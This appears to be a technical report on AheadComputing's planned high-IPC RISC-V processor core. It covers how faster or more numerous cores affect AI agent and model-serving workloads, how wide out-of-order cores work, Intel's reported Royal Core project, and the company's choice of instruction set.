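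The saving shrinks again when the model's time is included. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of total task time spent running local tools. The agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet and ran their tools on a rented machine with 24 virtual AMD cores. The table combines these shares with the savings above.

| Task | Local tools' share of total time | Saved if 27% of tool time scales | Saved if 47% scales | Saved if all of it scales |
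|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from stored documents | 62% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Coding | 39% | 3.5% | 6% | 13% |
| Web search | 10.5% | 1% | 2% | 3.5% |

Tasks on the slowest of the three coding tests took 95 seconds on average, and a task of that length would finish three to six seconds sooner with a faster core. The last column shows the limit for a core 1.5 times as fast when requests come one at a time. Document search may come closer to that limit than coding because it kept the CPU busy for most of each request. But its index took up 98 gigabytes of memory, and a faster core would still have to wait for data from that memory.

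These estimates are rough because they apply results from a desktop chip and one set of coding tasks to a cloud server and other kinds of work. They also cover only one task at a time, and a faster core can save much more time when requests form a queue.

### Why clock speed is an imperfect stand-in for IPC

AheadComputing wants to raise IPC, while the Brown team changed the clock speed. Under the iron law, the two changes have the same effect only if the other factors stay constant, and in practice they don't. A faster clock can't shorten the wait for data from main memory, which the team measured at about 80 nanoseconds. That wait lasts 200 ticks at 2.5 GHz and 440 ticks at 5.5 GHz, so the core completes fewer instructions per tick as the clock rises.

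A better core design can sometimes reduce the time a program spends waiting for memory, by fetching data before the program asks for it or by continuing with other instructions in the meantime. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much a high-IPC core would speed up programs that often wait for memory. The difference may be small for the tasks in the experiment, because slower memory hardly affected one agent.

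The experiment could also overestimate the benefit. A faster clock speeds up every instruction, along with the small caches inside each core. A gain in IPC is an average over many programs, and it comes from finding more instructions that can run at the same time. Some code has few such instructions, for instance when each calculation needs the previous result. A core with 1.5 times the average IPC might run one of an agent's tools twice as fast and another hardly any faster.

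In a separate run with one agent, Intel's profiling software showed that the cores were waiting for cache in 18.1 percent of clock ticks and may have been short of memory bandwidth in 6.1 percent. Adiletta and colleagues did not separate the levels of cache, which matters because waits for the caches inside a core shrink with a faster clock, while waits for the shared cache mostly depend on the uncore. The profile also includes the time to set up each task's sandbox, so it is weak evidence about the agent's own work.

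No one has published a comparison of high- and low-IPC cores running the same agent tasks at the same clock speed. AheadComputing could provide one by running such tasks on its planned test chip and publishing the results.

### Faster cores in model serving

Core speed may matter more for the CPU that manages the GPUs than for one that runs tools. Much of the managing CPU's work is launching kernels. In PyTorch, the most widely used software for AI models, a single CPU thread launches them in the standard "eager" mode. Extra cores can't share that work, but they can run other programs that would otherwise compete with the thread for CPU time, the problem that Chung and colleagues studied.

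*TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compared two machines at Carnegie Mellon University, one with an H100 GPU and an older Intel server CPU, the other with an H200 and a newer Intel server CPU. The job on each machine had six CPU cores. The newer CPU cut the time for preparing and launching GPU kernels by 10 to 29 percent. Total time fell by up to 14 percent, even though the H200's clock was about 10 percent slower.

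Mixture-of-experts models gained the most. At one setting, the small model OLMoE needed 9,305 kernel launches per token, compared with 848 for a conventional model, Llama 3.2 1B. Each launch takes at least 4.7 microseconds, so OLMoE's launches alone add about 44 milliseconds per token. The GPU was busy only 15.5 percent of the time.

But the comparison doesn't isolate core speed. The two CPUs' top clock speeds, 3.8 and 4.0 GHz, differ by only 5 percent, so most of the gain must come from something else in the newer CPU or the machine around it. The GPUs differ too. In one test with Llama, the CPU's part took 7 percent of the combined time and got 13 percent shorter, which should have cut the total by about 1 percent, but the team measured a 5 percent cut. The H200 has faster memory than the H100, which may account for the rest.

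The tests also used small models, one GPU and modest batches. Larger batches give the GPU more work per launch. With GPT-2, an old and very small model, CPU time stayed near 5 milliseconds as the batch grew from 1 request to 16, while GPU time rose from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds. If the CPU and GPU never worked at the same time, a core 1.5 times as fast would cut the total time by about 25 percent for one request but only 9 percent for 16. Mixture-of-experts models were still limited by the CPU in the largest batches tested, so faster cores should help them more.

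Software can reduce the same work. Vellaisamy and colleagues replaced Llama's standard attention step with FlashAttention-2, which combines several kernels into one, and cut the CPU's launch work by 7 to 24 percent, close to what the newer CPU achieved. Commercial servers often use recorded launches as well, which the eager-mode tests left out. *Blink* (2026) moves the whole serving process from the CPU to the GPU and a programmable network card. A faster core has to compete with all of these, but customers don't need to rewrite their serving software to benefit from it.

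### What more cores can do

One coding agent can rarely keep many cores busy. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. The agents made about one tool call for each call to the model, and later steps often depended on the exact result of earlier ones. This explains why a single agent in the Brown tests gained only 4 or 5 percent when it had eight cores instead of one.

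NVIDIA supports its similar case for Vera with records of 163,594 agent sessions. In one 33-minute session with Claude Code, the main agent spent most of the time working through one long sequence. NVIDIA argues that CPUs with very many cores give up the speed this sequence needs. But the sequence also includes the model's work on GPUs, and NVIDIA doesn't say how much of the 33 minutes a faster CPU could have saved.

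Some tools do use many cores. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Terminal-Bench tasks that involve heavy code execution, giving the sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. In the three tasks shown, extra cores shortened the tool's work until the model became the main source of delay. A machine can compile many files of a large program at the same time, so tasks that compile large programs gain far more from extra cores than the typical task in the Brown tests.

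The number of cores matters most when many agents share a machine. In another of the Brown experiments, eight agents ran on eight cores, one on each. Their mean time per task was 14 percent longer than for one agent on one core, probably because they competed for the shared cache and memory. The machine still did about seven times as much work in the same time, which no plausible gain in core speed could match.

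Choi and colleagues increased the number of cores from two to eight while a new request arrived every two seconds on average. The average time per request fell by a factor of 13 for document search, 1.88 for coding and 1.04 for web search. Quadrupling the cores can speed up a fixed amount of computing at most fourfold, so the rest of the 13-fold gain came from shorter queues and less competition between searches.

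A simple queueing model shows when extra cores are better than faster ones. If jobs arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and one core finishes an average of μ per second, a job takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds on average, including its wait.

| Jobs arriving per second | One core | One core, 1.5 times as fast | Two ordinary cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 s | 0.71 s | 1.00 s |
| 0.9 | 10.0 s | 1.67 s | 1.25 s |

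Under light load, jobs finish sooner with the faster core than with a second core because they rarely have to wait. Under heavy load, adding the second core helps more, though the faster core still cuts the time by a factor of six. The two options perform equally at about 0.59 jobs per second. The model assumes that the whole job speeds up with the core, so it overstates the benefit of faster cores wherever tools wait for disks or networks.

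The benefit also depends on the model's speed. When Choi and colleagues made the model's answers take three times as long, the benefit of going from two to eight cores for coding fell from a factor of 1.88 to 1.09. Slower answers spread out the tool calls, so fewer competed for the cores at once. As models get faster, tool calls will overlap more, making both extra cores and faster cores more valuable.

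A faster core doesn't help much when another part of the system, such as the disk, is the bottleneck. BigCodeBench, one of the three coding tests, wrote about 200 megabytes per second to disk even at the lowest rate of requests, close to the disk's limit of 207. Its tasks slowed down by a factor of 6.4 as requests became more frequent, which Choi and colleagues traced mainly to the disk.

AMD recommends fast cores for the CPUs that manage GPUs and higher core counts for agent workflows. It sells both kinds of CPU, so it has a commercial interest in recommending both, but its advice fits the measurements fairly well.

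### What better scheduling can do

Operators can often get more from the cores they already have. In the native setup that Choi and colleagues tested, every tool started as soon as an agent called it, even if all the cores were busy. Limiting the number of simultaneous document searches to the number of cores cut the average time per request by a factor of 3.23. The same limit made coding requests take 2.76 times as long, because tools that could have run side by side had to wait. A scheduler therefore has to take the kind of work into account.

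Choi and colleagues then ran all three kinds of agent together on six cores. They moved one core from web search to document search and limited the number of simultaneous searches. The average time per request fell by 32 percent, but web search took 28 percent longer, which some operators might not accept.

How agents are assigned to cores also affects their speed. Chang and colleagues ran eight copies of a software installation at once on 128 virtual cores. The copies took an average of 54 seconds when each had 16 cores to itself and 66 seconds when all eight shared the full set. That 1.22-fold difference is slightly larger than the gain a single agent got from more than twice the clock speed in the Brown tests, though the machines and tasks were different. Chang and colleagues did not determine which shared resource caused the slowdown.

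In data centers, idle cores are part of the problem. Yang and colleagues, from Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, found that CPUs in agent servers did little for long periods, then became very busy when tools ran. In one test, a single job led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. Their proposed server design, Agora, uses idle cores for other work until agents need them. Network World reports that Agora raised CPU use by about 30 percent and cut the longest delays by a factor of 2.5. Another scheduler, *SwarmX* (2026), reduced 99th-percentile delays by 44 to 52 percent in a production cluster with several million CPU cores.

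Some tool time goes to loading the software packages a sandbox needs before it can run an agent's code. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of sandboxes ready with different packages already loaded. Startup was 3 to 22 times as fast as with existing methods, and total running time fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. Even a factor of 1.3 is more than the Brown results imply for a core 1.5 times as fast.

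These methods mostly suit operators with many agents and many machines. Adiletta and colleagues note that a person or small company running agents locally may not have much hardware to schedule work across. They also argue that lending idle cores to other programs uses a server more fully but doesn't speed up the agent's own steps. A programmer running one agent on a workstation would gain little from a scheduler or an extra core, which is another reason for AheadComputing to start with workstations. Pre-loaded sandboxes and a faster model would still help that programmer.

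## How a processor core does more per clock cycle

A fast core raises its instructions per cycle (IPC) through out-of-order execution, in which it works on hundreds of instructions at once and runs each one as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. Time lost to wrong guesses about a program's path and to waiting for memory offsets much of the gain from handling more instructions per cycle. In a simple example with plausible penalties, a core that can handle twice as many is only 26 percent faster. AheadComputing says it prioritizes IPC over clock speed and core count, but it has not published its core's dimensions or any benchmark results.

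### Predicting branches

Instructions move through a core in stages, like cars on an assembly line. Early stages fetch and decode an instruction, and later ones run it and store the result. Recent cores have roughly 10 to 19 of these pipeline stages, according to Patterson's guide *Modern Microprocessors* (2001, last updated March 2026). A core's width is the number of instructions it can move through a stage in one cycle.

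The first difficulty is finding the right instructions to fetch. After a branch instruction, the program may continue in different places, depending for example on whether a number is greater than 7. About one instruction in seven was a branch in the tests behind jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Rate*, an independent collection of results from the standard SPEC CPU 2026 test programs. The core can't determine a branch's outcome until the branch is well into the pipeline, so it predicts the outcome from past behavior and continues down that path. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards the work and starts again from the branch. AMD's Zen 5 core usually loses about 15 cycles this way, up from 13 in the previous design, according to figures quoted in the forum thread *Zen 5 Architecture & Technical discussion*.

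Patterson puts the accuracy of the best branch predictors at about 95 to 97 percent. The remaining errors matter because a large core has to predict a hundred or so branches in a row to stay full of useful work. Arm's Cortex-X925, for example, can hold 768 instructions at once. If a program had five mispredictions per 1,000 instructions, scattered at random, a run of 768 would have none only about 2 percent of the time. With one misprediction per 1,000, it would have none about 46 percent of the time.

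Predictors have improved a good deal. The site jia.je ran ns-3, a program that simulates computer networks, on an AMD server chip from 2017, the EPYC 7551, and on a Ryzen 7 5700X, whose Zen 3 cores date from 2020. Mispredictions fell from 7.0 per 1,000 instructions on the older chip to 2.5 on the newer one, and IPC rose from 1.10 to 1.69. At 15 cycles each, the avoided mispredictions account for only about a fifth of the cycles saved, and the rest came from other parts of the core and its caches.

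A more accurate branch predictor usually needs larger tables and a longer record of past branches, which slow it down. In *Branch Prediction without the Full View of Global History*, Cai (2026) identifies this delay as one of the main obstacles, because the core needs a new prediction almost every cycle. A core can hide the delay by starting each prediction early, but it then has to prepare for every path the program might take in the meantime. Earlier designs that did this used 14.6 times the energy of an ordinary predictor. Cai, Deshmukh and Patt (2025) cut that to 1.5 times in *Enabling Ahead Prediction with Practical Energy Constraints*.

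Some branches depend on data with no pattern that a predictor can learn. *Timely, Efficient, and Accurate Branch Precomputation*, by Deshmukh, Cai and Patt, describes a way to run the few instructions that decide such a branch ahead of time. This can avoid a misprediction, but it takes up parts of the core that other instructions could use. Practical limits also influenced the latest branch prediction championship, where entries shifted from the most accurate designs to simpler ones that a chip company could build, according to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects.

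A wide core must also predict more than one branch per cycle, or it often can't fetch enough instructions to use its full width. AMD's Zen 5 looks two branches ahead. Chips and Cheese's *Zen 5's 2-Ahead Branch Predictor Unit* (2024) describes this as a 30-year-old idea that became practical as transistors got cheaper. Marr worked on the same problem early in her career. The University of Texas at Austin's *Branch Prediction Publications* lists a 1993 paper by Yeh, Marr and Patt on predicting several branches at once to fetch instructions faster.

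### Fetching, decoding and renaming

The core fetches instructions from the instruction cache, a small memory beside the pipeline. Large server programs don't fit in it, so the core has to wait for instructions from slower caches farther away. According to Dangling Pointers' *Skia*, the research paper on Skia, a technique for reducing these waits, cites work in which the front end of the core limited more than half of performance. A larger instruction cache would hold more of the program but take longer to read. That can add a pipeline stage, which lengthens the delay after every misprediction.

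Decoders then turn each instruction into signals that control the rest of the core. Extra decoders take up area and use power, and how much depends partly on the instruction set. They help only when the predictor and the cache can supply enough instructions.

The next step, renaming, removes conflicts that come from reusing storage. Programs keep the values they are working on in registers, and RISC-V has 32 of these for whole numbers. Suppose a program calculates a price in register 5, uses it, and then calculates a date in the same register. The two calculations are unrelated, but the date can't overwrite the price while the price is still needed. The core has a larger pool of hidden registers and assigns a fresh one to each new result, so it can work on the price and the date at the same time.

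Renaming gets harder quickly as a core gets wider. The core must check whether each instruction in a group uses a result from an earlier one in the same group. A group of eight has 28 pairs to check, and a group of 16 has 120. If the checks take too long, the core needs a slower clock or another pipeline stage. *Alternate Path Fetch*, by Deshmukh, Cai and Patt, names renaming and the number of branches a core can predict per cycle as obstacles to wider designs. It also points out that a wider front end fetches more useless instructions after each misprediction.

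### Reordering and running instructions

After renaming, each instruction gets a place in the reorder buffer, which keeps track of the program's original order. Instructions may finish in any order, but the core makes their results permanent only in program order. If a branch prediction is wrong, the core can discard everything after the branch without damaging the program's data.

The size of this buffer limits how far the core can work ahead. Reading from main memory took about 80 nanoseconds in the Brown University tests, or 320 cycles at 4 GHz. If the oldest instruction is waiting for such a read, an eight-wide core that keeps fetching at full speed fills a 768-entry buffer in 96 cycles, then has to stop taking in instructions until the data arrives. To continue at full speed for the whole wait, it would need 2,560 entries and enough hidden registers for their results.

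Schedulers hold the instructions whose inputs aren't ready. Whenever a result arrives, a scheduler compares the result's label with the inputs of every waiting instruction, then chooses which of the ready ones to run. If the scheduler holds too few instructions, the core can't find independent work behind a blocked one, but a larger scheduler takes longer and uses more power for each comparison. If a comparison takes more than one cycle, even simple additions that depend on each other can no longer run in consecutive cycles. Designers often divide the scheduler into several small ones, but one may then fill up while another has space.

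Execution units do the arithmetic. An adder is small, so the main difficulty in having many of them is the wiring that takes each result straight to any unit that may need it next. If every unit can send results to every other, doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the connections. A program with few independent instructions gains nothing from extra units. To calculate *a = b × c* and then *d = a + 1*, the core must finish the multiplication first, however many adders are free. According to Heise online's *Intel plans virtual "super processor cores"*, the fastest single core needs as many parallel units as possible, but such a core takes up a lot of silicon and uses a lot of power.

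### Loads, stores and caches

A load reads data from memory, and a store writes it. They are difficult to reorder because the core may not yet have calculated their addresses. If a load runs before a store that comes earlier in the program and uses the same address, it gets the old value. Waiting for every earlier store would be safe but slow, so the core predicts which loads can go ahead and repeats the work if a prediction is wrong. The queues that check for these mistakes compare many addresses at once, so they use more power and time as they grow.

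The core first checks a small cache that it can read in a few cycles. If the data isn't there, it tries larger and slower caches, then main memory. Enlarging the nearest cache reduces misses but may make every load take longer. A slower clock leaves more time per cycle to use larger structures, so designers often give up some clock speed to raise IPC.

Prefetchers reduce the waits by fetching data before the program needs it. They work well when a program reads through a list in order, but much worse when each address depends on the previous piece of data. A wrong prefetch wastes memory bandwidth and may push useful data out of the cache.

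In a talk at University College London, Ros (2026) broke down how the instruction slots in a core's pipeline were used. Only 32.0 percent went to instructions that the program needed. Problems in fetching and decoding took up 23.5 percent, memory delays 20.5 percent, wrong predictions 15.4 percent, and limits inside the execution part of the core 8.5 percent. The shares vary from program to program, but in this breakdown, eliminating any one source of loss would not double IPC. Without memory delays, for example, the core would still lose almost half its slots to other causes.

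### What doubling the width achieves

An eight-wide core needs at least 125 cycles to run 1,000 instructions. If it mispredicts five branches and each mistake adds 15 cycles, the total rises by 75 to 200 cycles, for an IPC of 5. Doubling the core's width halves the original 125 cycles but still leaves the 75 cycles lost to mispredictions. The total falls to 137.5 cycles, so IPC rises to about 7.3 instead of doubling to 10.

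Now suppose one load per 1,000 instructions has to go to memory, and the core stalls for 100 cycles even after hiding as much of the wait as it can.

| Core | Instructions | Mispredictions | Memory | Total cycles | IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-wide, no memory stall | 125 | 75 | 0 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 16-wide, no memory stall | 62.5 | 75 | 0 | 137.5 | 7.3 |
| 8-wide, one stall | 125 | 75 | 100 | 300 | 3.3 |
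| 16-wide, one stall | 62.5 | 75 | 100 | 237.5 | 4.2 |
| 16-wide, one stall, half the mispredictions | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 200 | 5.0 |

With the memory stall included, doubling the width raises IPC by 26 percent. The designers would also have to halve the mispredictions to make the core 1.5 times as fast. Even unlimited width would raise IPC only to 5.7. The parts of the core therefore have to improve together, which favors a company whose founders have worked on most of them.

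The example overstates the benefit of wide cores because it assumes that the program always has enough independent instructions. It also adds the penalties together, although they can affect each other. A mispredicted branch may depend on data still on its way from memory, so the core continues down the wrong path until the data arrives. In other cases, two delays overlap, and the total delay is shorter than their sum. *The Fallacy of Independent Ceilings* (2026) examines this interaction between loads and branches.

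A real program can also lose time to limits that the example leaves out. On the Zen 3 chip, the compression program zstd had 3.4 mispredictions per 1,000 instructions and an IPC of 2.13, so 1,000 instructions took 469 cycles. At its full width of six instructions per cycle, Zen 3 would need only 167 cycles. The mispredictions added about 44 more, at 13 cycles each. The rest, more than half the total, went to memory delays, chains of dependent instructions and other limits, which extra width would barely affect.

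### How current cores compare

IPC is easy to compare between chips with the same instruction set. Across all of jia.je's integer tests, IPC averages 1.78 for the EPYC 7551 and 2.47 for the Ryzen, a 39 percent increase between cores released about three years apart. This increase probably understates the progress, because the older chip ran at only 2.5 GHz and so lost fewer cycles to each wait for memory.

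IPC can mislead when comparing processors with different instruction sets, because the same program may need more instructions on one than on another. A benchmark score divided by clock speed is a fairer measure of work per cycle. SPEC CPU 2026 suits this purpose well because its integer tests include a Python interpreter, a database and compilers, all of which coding agents commonly use.

The single-core scores in the table come from jia.je and from results published by SPEC, the consortium behind the test. The widths come from Patterson.

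| Core | Width | Clock | Score | Score per GHz | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 3 | 6 | 4.65 GHz | 3.87 | 0.83 | jia.je |
| Apple M1 | 8 | 3.2 GHz | 4.31 | 1.35 | jia.je |
| AMD Zen 5 (laptop) | 8 | up to 5.1 GHz | 5.00 | about 0.98 | Arm |
| Arm Cortex-X925 | 10 | 3.9 GHz | 5.97 | 1.53 | Arm |

Apple's M1 did about 1.6 times as much work per cycle as Zen 3, a core from the same year. The Cortex-X925 has a similar lead over Zen 5, though Arm ran both of those tests and has an interest in the result. If the Zen 5 chip ran below its top speed, the gap is smaller. Even so, a new core that did 1.5 times as much per cycle as Zen 5 would only roughly match the Cortex-X925, which Arm already sells.

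The first two rows use the same compiler settings, while the last two come from separate tests, so small differences between the pairs mean little. On a Chinese Loongson chip, jia.je raised the score by 8 percent by changing only how the programs were compiled and how they manage memory. Dividing the score by clock speed also favors chips with slower clocks, although the effect is small between similar speeds. In jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026), performance on an Intel Core i9-14900K rose almost in proportion to the clock between 5.7 and 6.0 GHz.

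Width figures also need careful reading. Patterson lists a width of 12 for Intel's Golden Cove core and 8 for Zen 5, but Golden Cove can take in only six new instructions per cycle. The 12 is the number of instructions its units can start at once, some of which may have been waiting, so it is a poor guide to the IPC the core can sustain.

Apple's M5 Pro, which came out in March 2026, has ten-wide main cores. In results from SPEC (2026), it was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the M1 on three of the first four tests. If it ran at about 4.6 GHz, the higher clock speed accounts for most of that gain, and work per cycle grew by only 2 to 28 percent in more than five years. In the fourth test, the chess program Stockfish, work per cycle grew by about 67 percent, perhaps because newer instructions each handle more data. These figures are rough because the two chips ran differently compiled programs,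 but Apple, whose cores have some of the highest IPC, seems to have gained much of its recent speed from higher clock speeds.

High IPC no longer requires a very low clock. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme is nine-wide and reaches 5.0 GHz, while competing laptop chips from Intel and AMD reach 5.1 and 5.0 GHz, according to Signal65's *Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme Performance*, which Qualcomm commissioned. Because these clocks are so close, differences in single-core speed come mostly from core design. This supports AheadComputing's decision to target IPC, though its competitors are targeting it too.

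### Diminishing returns

Arm's recent cores provide some of the best evidence for the skeptical case. The Cortex-X925 can hold twice as many instructions in flight as its predecessor, the Cortex-X4, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Launches Next-Gen Flagship Cortex-X925*. Arm also added a fourth unit for loads and doubled the bandwidth of the data and instruction caches. Together, these changes raised IPC by only about 7 percent on a standard SPEC integer test, XPU.pub reported. The clock speed was 12 to 17 percent higher than in phone chips that used the X4, so it contributed more to the improvement on that test than the larger core did.

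By a rule of thumb named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, a core's performance grows with the square root of its area. A core 1.5 times as fast would then need 2.25 times the area. A chip designer could instead fit two ordinary cores in that space, which would do more total work if there were enough jobs for both. The rule is approximate, and a better design can beat it, but it explains why server chips often have many modest cores instead of a few large ones.

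To get around this trade-off, Intel has applied for patents on "software-defined supercores," in which several smaller cores work together on one program when it needs more speed. The goal is to overcome the diminishing returns of making each core bigger, according to KitGuru's *Intel publishes new patent for "software defined super cores"*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel files patent for 'Software Defined Supercore'* notes that the design would help only if the program has enough parallel work, and that Intel may never build it. The cores would also have to exchange results quickly, since moving a chain of dependent instructions between cores could take longer than the time saved.

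Marr told SiliconANGLE in January 2026 that "people always think there's a limit" and that they have always been wrong. The record partly supports her. AMD's 39 percent gain came after decades of work on the same kind of core, and in 2020 the M1 did far more per cycle than its x86 competitors. But the skeptical argument is mainly that each further gain takes more silicon, power and engineering time, even if IPC can go on rising for years. AheadComputing, with $53 million, has less of all three than Apple or Arm.

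Pearce, quoted in PC Gamer's *Ex-Intel engineers are developing the 'biggest, baddest CPU in the world'*, argues that new manufacturing processes still supply more transistors, but adding cores brings smaller gains than it used to. He concludes that designers should use the extra transistors for "increasing the functions for each core rather than increasing the number of cores." This argument applies better to a single coding agent than to a server with hundreds of them.

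The X925 also shows that a large core can work well when its parts are in balance. A 2026 test by Chips and Cheese, quoted by OSnews, found that it could compete with desktop processors at about 4 GHz. The reviewers called its out-of-order engine "truly gargantuan," but also credited its fast branch predictor and how few situations slow it down. A newcomer has to get all of these details right too, and most show up only when real programs run on the finished design.

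### What AheadComputing has disclosed

"AheadComputing is doing the biggest, baddest CPU in the world," Marr told The Oregonian in 2025, as quoted by Jacobs in *Former Intel engineers form AheadComputing to break CPU performance limits*. The company has also promised to lead in both performance and performance per watt, with large gains in each generation. Those two aims tend to conflict, because the last few percent of speed usually take the most energy. PC Gamer found no detail on how AheadComputing would meet these goals beyond its focus on IPC.

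Eclipse adds that the company is developing a "core compute complex" along with the core. The term usually means a group of cores with shared cache and the connections between them. Designing these together makes sense because a fast core loses much of its advantage if the shared cache is slow. Neither company has given the core's width, the size of its reorder buffer or caches, its target clock speed, or its area and power use. Without at least some of these figures, outsiders can't estimate its IPC even roughly.

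AheadComputing had published no measured or simulated benchmark figures by early December 2026. Design teams normally simulate a core in detail long before they make a chip, so the company almost certainly has estimates. It may be showing them privately to potential customers, which is common in the licensing business. Simulated results depend heavily on the assumed clock speed and memory, and a public figure would be hard to check.

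The closest thing AheadComputing has to a technical publication is a research paper on Skia, written with Texas A&M, Princeton and Intel. A processor core fetches instructions in fixed blocks but often jumps into or out of the middle of one. The unused parts may contain branches the core will need soon, which the researchers call shadow branches. Skia decodes these branches in advance and stores where they lead, so the core can fetch the right instructions sooner. Skia improved performance nearly twice as much as adding the same amount of storage to the existing table of branches, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Skia* (2025).

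That article lists two of its authors, Bhargav Reddy Godala and Gino Chacon, as senior CPU architects at AheadComputing. *Exposing Shadow Branches* (Pepi, Godala and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, listed Godala at Princeton and Chacon at Intel, so they had evidently done much of the work before they joined the company. Both also contributed to *Correct Wrong Path* (Godala, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which deals with the instructions a core runs after a misprediction. AheadComputing has therefore hired people with recent research on one of the hardest parts of a wide core, though neither paper shows whether the company's design uses their ideas.

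No patent or published application in AheadComputing's own name had been found by early December 2026. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so anything the company filed after early June 2025 could still be secret. The founders have many earlier patents. In 2024, hist78 copied the company's team page into a chip industry forum post, *Everyone deserves a better computer, AheadComputing creates compelling RISC-V core IP*. The page lists more than 40 patents for Marr, more than 19 for Pearce, more than 50 for Srinivasan and more than 15 for Dechene.

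These numbers show long experience with CPU design, but they don't mean AheadComputing has rights to the patents. Employers usually own the patents on their engineers' work, and the founders spent most of their careers at Intel. If one of those patents covers an idea AheadComputing needs, the company would have to find another solution or get a license from Intel.

### The large core at Intel

The founders had a similar goal before they left Intel. According to the same team page, their group was developing a CPU core with "a novel microarchitecture," meant to give Intel's future products the best performance and performance per watt. The page doesn't name the project, but heise online's *Leading Intel engineers found RISC-V company* identifies it as Royal Core and says Keller reportedly set up the group while he was at Intel.

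Intel confirmed that the group existed, but most public information about Royal Core comes from leaks. In August 2024, the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead claimed that Intel had dissolved the group and canceled Beast Lake, a desktop processor that was to use the design. Intel never officially mentioned Beast Lake. Heise online considered the channel unreliable but thought the founding of AheadComputing made the claim more credible.

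The leaks also claimed that Beast Lake would have had twice the IPC of Raptor Lake, Intel's 2022 desktop processor, according to TweakTown's *Intel's scrapped Beast Lake CPU rumored with 2x IPC over Raptor Lake*. In the worked example, doubling IPC would mean halving the time for instructions, mispredictions and memory stalls all at once. No chip or test result has surfaced to support the figure, and TechRadar's *Intel has reportedly canceled Beast Lake and its follow-up* advised readers to treat the leak with great caution.

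Reports disagree about how the design worked and when it would have appeared. All of them mention "rentable units" as a replacement for Hyper-Threading. Heise online says these would have split one program's work across several cores, while TweakTown describes a large core that could divide into smaller ones when there were more programs to run. Heise online expected parts of Royal Core in Beast Lake from around 2026, but Notebookcheck reported that Nova Lake would have been the first version, followed by Beast Lake in 2027.

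Some of the work may have survived inside Intel. Notebookcheck reported that a later Intel job posting mentioned a "Unified Core team." One of Royal Core's alleged goals was to replace Intel's separate fast and efficient cores with a single type, but the posting doesn't show that the team uses anything from that project.

AheadComputing is probably pursuing the same goal, since the same people left to build a very large core at about the time Intel reportedly gave theirs up. They can use what they learned about which ideas worked in simulation, and that could save them years. But they can't take Intel's designs, and they have to write and test new ones for a different instruction set. Intel's reported decision doesn't settle whether the old design was good, because the company was cutting costs throughout the business and may have dropped a promising core that was too expensive to finish.

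## Why the company chose the RISC-V instruction set

AheadComputing probably chose RISC-V mainly because a startup can design RISC-V cores and license them to others without anyone's permission. The instruction set seems to have little effect on the speed of ordinary programs. In recent tests, a RISC-V chip ran only about 8 percent more instructions than an Intel chip for the same work, but it would have needed roughly 4.6 times as long, because its core did less per cycle and had a slower clock. Software is the bigger obstacle. Linux and the common programming tools run on RISC-V, but Red Hat's version of Linux for businesses was still a preview in late 2026, and a data center operator would need a large gain in speed to justify the move.

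### What an instruction set fixes

An instruction set defines the commands a program may use, the pattern of bits for each command, the registers a program can see, and the rules for reading and writing memory. In an article in Communications of the ACM, David Patterson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it the "basic vocabulary" of hardware and software.

A compiler translates a program into the machine code of one instruction set. A program compiled for x86 therefore won't run on a RISC-V chip until someone recompiles it or runs it in an emulator, which translates the instructions as the program runs and is usually much slower. The core's designers decide what the instruction set doesn't specify, including the core's width, branch predictor, caches and clock speed.

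### Who may build x86, Arm and RISC-V cores

In practice, only Intel and AMD make x86 processors for the general market, as The Component Club's *RISC-V Processors Moving To a Datacenter Near You* (2026) points out. The 64-bit version of x86 dates from 2003, so its first patents should have expired, but many current programs also use newer instructions.

Most Arm customers license a finished core, but a few, including Apple, have an architectural license that lets them design their own. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, explains in an interview on TechYes that these custom cores must still run Arm instructions so that software stays compatible. Apple pays Arm a royalty, as other customers do.

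Anyone may use the RISC-V instruction set and its approved extensions without royalties, according to a presentation in *RISC-V* by Moore (2026), marketing director of RISC-V International, the nonprofit that maintains the standard. RISC-V has no owner who can refuse a license. Because only the standard is free, AheadComputing can keep its core design secret and charge for it. A customer that chooses RISC-V to avoid Arm's fees would therefore pay AheadComputing instead.

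These terms left the company little choice. It would have needed a license from its largest competitor to sell cores with Arm's instruction set, and x86 was effectively closed to it. Marr made a similar point more positively in Electronics Weekly's *Ex-Intel team raise $21.5m to pursue RISC-V for AI* (2025), arguing that the open RISC-V ecosystem has room for hundreds of companies, unlike those of Arm and Intel.

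### Marr's technical argument

Marr also gave technical reasons in her January 2026 interview with SiliconANGLE. She acknowledged that x86 has more software than any other instruction set, but argued that decades of compatibility make it hard to change quickly. Arm is strong in mobile devices but controls its ecosystem through licensing. RISC-V is already common in the small control processors inside large companies' products, and its open standard lets designers change more.

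Instructions in x86 vary from 1 to 15 bytes, so the decoders have to work out where each one starts before they can handle several at once. Designers also have to test old features that few programs still use. A RISC-V team avoids much of this work, which matters to a company with 120 employees. But Intel and AMD solved these problems long ago, and they have far more engineers to maintain the solutions.

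Arm's control of its instruction set has become more of a concern for its customers since it began selling its own chips. In *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, Thompson remarks that Haas used to be the only chief executive he talked to whose company only licensed designs. A chipmaker that licenses Arm cores may now compete with its supplier. However, Apple and Qualcomm have designed some of the fastest cores on the market for Arm's instruction set, so Arm's rules leave plenty of room for a new microarchitecture.

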